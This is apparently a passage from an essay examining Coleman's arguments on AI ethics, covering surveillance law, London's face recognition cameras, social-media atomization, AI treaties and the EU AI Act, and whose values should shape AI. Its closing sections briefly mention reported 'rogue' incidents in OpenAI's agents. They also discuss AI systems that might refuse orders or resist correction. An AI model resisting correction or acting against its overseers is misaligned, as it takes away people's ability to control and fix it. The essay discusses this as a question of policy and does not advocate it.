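Face recognition doesn't present the same dilemma, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and better software can reduce mistakes for everyone. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that Britain has bought replacement police software that can run with no significant differences between groups. But software that recognises everyone equally well also makes surveillance more effective.

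### Privacy and pandemic tracking

On the Getting Smart podcast in 2020, Coleman discussed phone apps that could use people's movements to warn them about Covid cases. Coleman put saving lives first but feared "authoritarian power grabs" amid the panic. The same data could serve either purpose, and Coleman thought the outcome would depend on who held it, and therefore on moral courage and ethical leadership.

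Human rights law allows a government to limit the right to privacy in article 12 only if the limit is legal, necessary and proportionate. Legality requires a public law that is clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use their powers. Necessity means that the measure must serve a legitimate aim, such as public health, and that nothing less intrusive would achieve it. Proportionality means that the benefit must be large enough to justify the intrusion.

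A government might want to record everywhere each citizen goes in order to slow the spread of a disease. Protecting health is a legitimate aim, but the plan probably fails the necessity test if phones can instead exchange anonymous codes over Bluetooth and warn their owners of contact with an infected person. Even this less intrusive app needs a law specifying who may see the data and when officials must delete it. The benefit shrinks as infections fall, so a measure that was proportionate at first may not remain so.

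Rules on surveillance data matter even where people trust the government, as in Singapore. Ministers there had said that data from the TraceTogether app would be used only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 the government acknowledged that police could obtain it for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited this to serious crimes. A clear legal limit from the start would have protected users better than a minister's assurance.

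The test is harder to apply early in an emergency, when nobody knows how well an app will work. Judges may then defer to the government, and Coleman's concern about the character of leaders becomes more relevant.

### London's cameras

A current dispute in London shows how much can depend on which part of the test a court considers. The Metropolitan Police use live face recognition cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. In 2024 the system mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime, for his brother, who was on the list. According to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, officers stopped Thompson and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in court.

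The challengers lost in April 2026. The main question was whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights, and the judges held that it was. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that such a narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The ruling is mostly about legality, so it does not show that any particular use of the cameras is necessary or proportionate. It also settles little about bias, because the court said the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted" (Biometric Update, *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*).

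The force has since expanded its plans. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail unless police are allowed to use technology to keep up with criminals. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). One of those arrests led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports plans for permanent cameras on Oxford Street, one of London's busiest shopping streets, from December.

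The Croydon figures work out at about 2,700 people scanned for each arrest. Whether that is proportionate depends on how serious the offences were and what happens to everyone else's data. To show that the scanning was necessary, the police would also need to show that the same officers could not have caught these people by less intrusive means.

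## Concentrated power and who should set the rules

Coleman worries more about people who hold data and answer to hardly anyone than about the police who run London's cameras, who answer to courts and elected politicians. On the Getting Smart podcast, Coleman said that trouble starts when only a few companies or a few autocrats have access to the data. Coleman added that people who build these tools purely for profit cannot also give the common good the attention it needs.

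Harms caused by companies and by autocrats need different remedies. An advertising company wants people's attention and money, and a government can restrain it with laws on data, competition or advertising. Those laws won't restrain an autocrat, who controls the government. Profit also explains only part of the harm. Chicago's police didn't make their list to earn money, and Singapore's police had no commercial reason to want contact-tracing data.

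### The Age of Atomization

Coleman's fullest account of how the profit motive affects people is *The Age of Atomization* (2023), an essay about life online. Coleman argues that people have mostly adapted to new technology and steered it towards justice. Printing, the telegraph and television spread information widely, but people still had to meet at work, at school and in the public square, and find some common ground there. In the last decade or so, much of that life has moved onto phones. Coleman calls the result atomization, the splitting of society into isolated people, each served a personalised stream of content.

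Coleman blames advertising, which earns platforms more when people click and scroll for longer. Platforms therefore collect data on what holds each person's attention and supply more of it. Feeds gradually show more extreme posts and quarrels because these attract more likes than nuance does. Few users notice the change because they believe they are choosing what they see. The profits go to a small group of technology and media owners, who lose money when people log off. Coleman expected generative AI to make the problem worse by helping people fabricate convincing content.

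Research supports some of this. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm picked for people with the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's picks contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. The effect on people's politics is less clear. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms but did not become measurably less polarised. Three months may be too short to undo years of habit, especially when everyone else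 keeps the old feed.

Coleman proposes starting with "digital third places", non-commercial sites run by people and algorithms. A third place is somewhere other than home or work where people meet, such as a café or library. Coleman cites as a prototype New Public, a project that encourages technologists and others to create healthier public spaces online.

A site without advertising has little reason to keep people scrolling, so the proposal addresses the cause Coleman identifies. But Coleman doesn't explain who would pay for these sites or why people would move to them. Wikipedia, one of the world's most visited sites, runs largely on donations, though people mostly go there to look things up. Nonprofit social networks such as Mastodon have stayed tiny compared with commercial ones, probably because people want to be where their friends are. The EU has instead tried regulation through its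 Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

### Treaties and laws

Third places would leave the big companies about as powerful as before. Coleman also wants AI treaties, modelled on climate protocols, constitutional amendments and weapons bans.

These models have very different records. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has probably done best. Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, so the drafters banned purposes rather than substances, and international inspectors visit factories to check. By 2023 those inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared. AI also has both peaceful and military uses, which makes a ban on purposes worth copying, but software is much harder to inspect than a chemical plant.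 No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate, and Canada withdrew from it. Courts can enforce constitutional amendments, but these apply in only one country and usually restrain its government, not its companies.

The closest equivalent to Coleman's treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it.

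The convention binds nobody yet. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member, and its 27 states do not ratify separately because it joins on their behalf under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The three ratifications must therefore come from the other 19 Council of Europe members, 15 of which have signed.

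Even in force, the convention would be poorly suited to the problems Coleman describes. It would apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For all other companies, a government would only have to "address risks and impacts", and could choose how. The EU and Norway have promised to apply the convention's principles to private companies, while Ukraine has opted for other measures. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises this lack of clarity about the private sector and the blanket exemption for national security. That exemption could leave an autocrat's security services with no obligations under the convention.

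The EU's AI Act already binds companies and governments alike. As passed in 2024, it bans eight uses of AI.

| Banned use | Main limit on the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | The technique must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | The same test of harm |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour | The resulting treatment must be unjustified or out of context |
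| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face recognition databases from images online or on CCTV | Covers only untargeted collection |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer such things as race, politics, religion or sexuality | Police may sort some lawfully collected data |
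| Live face recognition by police in public places | Allowed for some serious crimes, threats to life and missing people |

These bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They cover several things Coleman objects to. Police in the EU could not scan shoppers for everyone on a broad watchlist, as London's police can. A list like Chicago's would probably be illegal if officers relied on the score alone, but forecasts of where crime will happen are mostly still legal, as is ordinary personalised advertising. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security. The EU will implement the convention only through the Act and its other laws, so ratifying it probably changed little for European companies.

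Britain has signed the convention but has no general AI law. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the existing law as "patchy and confused" and criticises how easily powerful developers pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A local council that buys software to rank benefit claims, for instance, might be liable for errors that only the developer could have found. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm.

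UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) recommends banning some uses outright, requiring advance approval for other high-risk systems, and placing duties on everyone from designers to users. A single regulator would have the power to punish wrongdoing. At present, British regulators cannot test a system before its release or block it, and developers deal with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily.

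The committee cannot compel ministers to do any of this. Their reply was due on 14 November, but they had not issued one, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December. Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* records that the government has said it will implement the convention through existing human rights law and sector regulators, which is much the same arrangement that the committee found inadequate.

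### Do leaders agree on values more easily?

Coleman argued in The Next Web that leaders may agree on values more easily than they can enforce rules, and that better policy would follow.

Leaders found it easier to agree on values. In November 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which has far more support than any AI treaty. They included China and Russia but not the United States, which was not a member at the time. The governments endorsed human rights and dignity, peaceful and just societies, diversity, and a flourishing environment. They also agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

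The prediction about policy has been less accurate. The recommendation is not binding, and the Chinese government endorsed it while running what is probably the world's largest surveillance system. Governments agreed easily partly because it committed them to so little. They can also endorse fairness while meaning different things by it, as the dispute over the COMPAS risk score shows. Enforceable rules are still possible. The EU went from a first proposal to an act with large fines in about three years, helped by a parliament and courts that its members already shared.

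UNESCO's members addressed their principles to the people who make and use AI, and insisted that people keep ultimate responsibility. They did not try to give machines a conscience either. In practice, instilling values in machines is up to the companies that train them.

### Whose conscience?

Coleman asks "whose conscience should it be?" but doesn't settle on an answer. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, gave one in 2023, when it published a "constitution", a list of principles drawn partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the training method. The model answers a question, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. Engineers train the model on the improved answers. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and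 these choices guide a further round of training. Within four years of Coleman's book, engineers were using the Declaration to train a machine, which is close to what Coleman had asked for.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution*, which explains the company's reasons and relies more on judgement than on rules. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic concedes in the document that a wiser civilisation would develop AI with more caution and "less commercial pressure", which is more or less Coleman's complaint about profit.

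Microsoft puts more weight on obedience. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a September draft that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

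Coleman told Seattle24x7 that values are deeper than rules, and that people who act on their values follow rules only when they judge that the two agree. Both companies depart from this view. Microsoft's draft forbids a model to treat its rules that way. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values, but for now it wants Claude to put not undermining human oversight ahead of acting on them, because training might have produced bad values without anyone noticing. That is a good reason for caution, even though a person who breaks an unjust rule may be admirable, because a machine with a slightly mistaken idea of justice could break good rules in millions of conversations.

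Coleman also wants the widest possible range of people to help shape AI, and company documents do poorly by that standard. Anthropic consulted outside experts on its constitution, but its own staff wrote it and can rewrite it. The company has also tried a more democratic process, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), which asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The public's version overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half and put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. A model trained on it was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's version and showed less social bias. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3. But the company decided which of the public's suggestions to use, and people outside the United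 States had no say.

Handing the decision to governments could be worse. China has used the law to instil values in AI since August 2023, when it began requiring public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Companies there have to make their models avoid politically forbidden topics. When a company publishes its own document, outsiders can at least criticise it and customers can choose another model.

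Human rights look like the natural compromise, because most governments have already accepted them and no company wrote them. In *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance*, Smuha (2021) examines the objections that human rights are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract to guide AI policy. Smuha rejects all four but thinks appeals to human rights will achieve little until legislators turn those rights into specific rules and strengthen enforcement.

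Peng Chun Chang of China, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Hansa Mehta of India all helped to draft the Universal Declaration, and dissidents in many non-Western countries have since relied on it, so the charge of Western bias is weaker than it sounds. Human rights are abstract, though, which makes them hard to apply when training a model. An engineer can't tell from a right to equality which mistakes to tolerate, but specific laws can help.

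The objection about individualism matters most for Coleman, because atomization is hard to describe as a violation of anyone's rights. Each user agreed to the feed and may lose little from it, even if public debate gets worse for everyone. In *Beyond the Individual* (2021), Smuha calls such damage societal harm and looks to environmental law for remedies. People can often challenge pollution without proving that it harmed them personally, and public bodies monitor it whether or not anyone complains. Similar rules for AI would add to individual rights without replacing them.

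### Atomization or alignment?

In the 2023 essay, Coleman wrote that we should fear the technology's "alignment risk" less than what atomization foretells about how we will use our tools. Alignment risk is the danger that an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Coleman made the comparison in one sentence and didn't argue for it further.

There is a strong case for the opposite ranking. A lonely and polarised society can still change course by regulating its platforms or building better ones. People might get no second chance with a highly capable system that had the wrong aim and could resist correction. Even a united and generous society could build such a system by accident, because engineers still have no reliable way to check what a trained model is aiming at. Friendlier online communities would not have prevented the misbehaviour that OpenAI has disclosed in its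 own agents. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had published 19 such cases by mid-October 2026.

Coleman could reply that people decide how fast to build these systems and how much freedom to give them. Companies competing for profit may cut corners on safety, and a public that can't agree on basic facts will struggle to make them slow down. This is plausible, but if atomization is one of the causes of alignment risk, there is still little reason to fear that risk less.

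The remark also seems to conflict with Coleman's 2019 call in The Next Web to put values into machines "to ensure our coexistence with them", which sounds very much like a worry about alignment. But Coleman also told Seattle24x7, "It's not technology we have to fear, it's people." On this view, the two could be reconciled if the purpose of a machine's values is to restrain the people who would misuse it. A machine that did exactly what an autocrat wanted would be aligned with its user, and it would be just what Coleman fears.

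A machine that can restrain an autocrat must be able to refuse orders, though, and if its values are wrong, it may also refuse correction from decent people. Seattle24x7 presents the computer scientist Stuart Russell as Coleman's ally on instilling values in machines, but in *Human Compatible* (2019) he warns against building in a fixed set of values, because a mistake could be catastrophic. He would have machines remain unsure what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction. The more Coleman relies on machines to restrain powerful people, the more it matters that engineers get the machines' values right, and the harder it is to treat alignment as the lesser worry.
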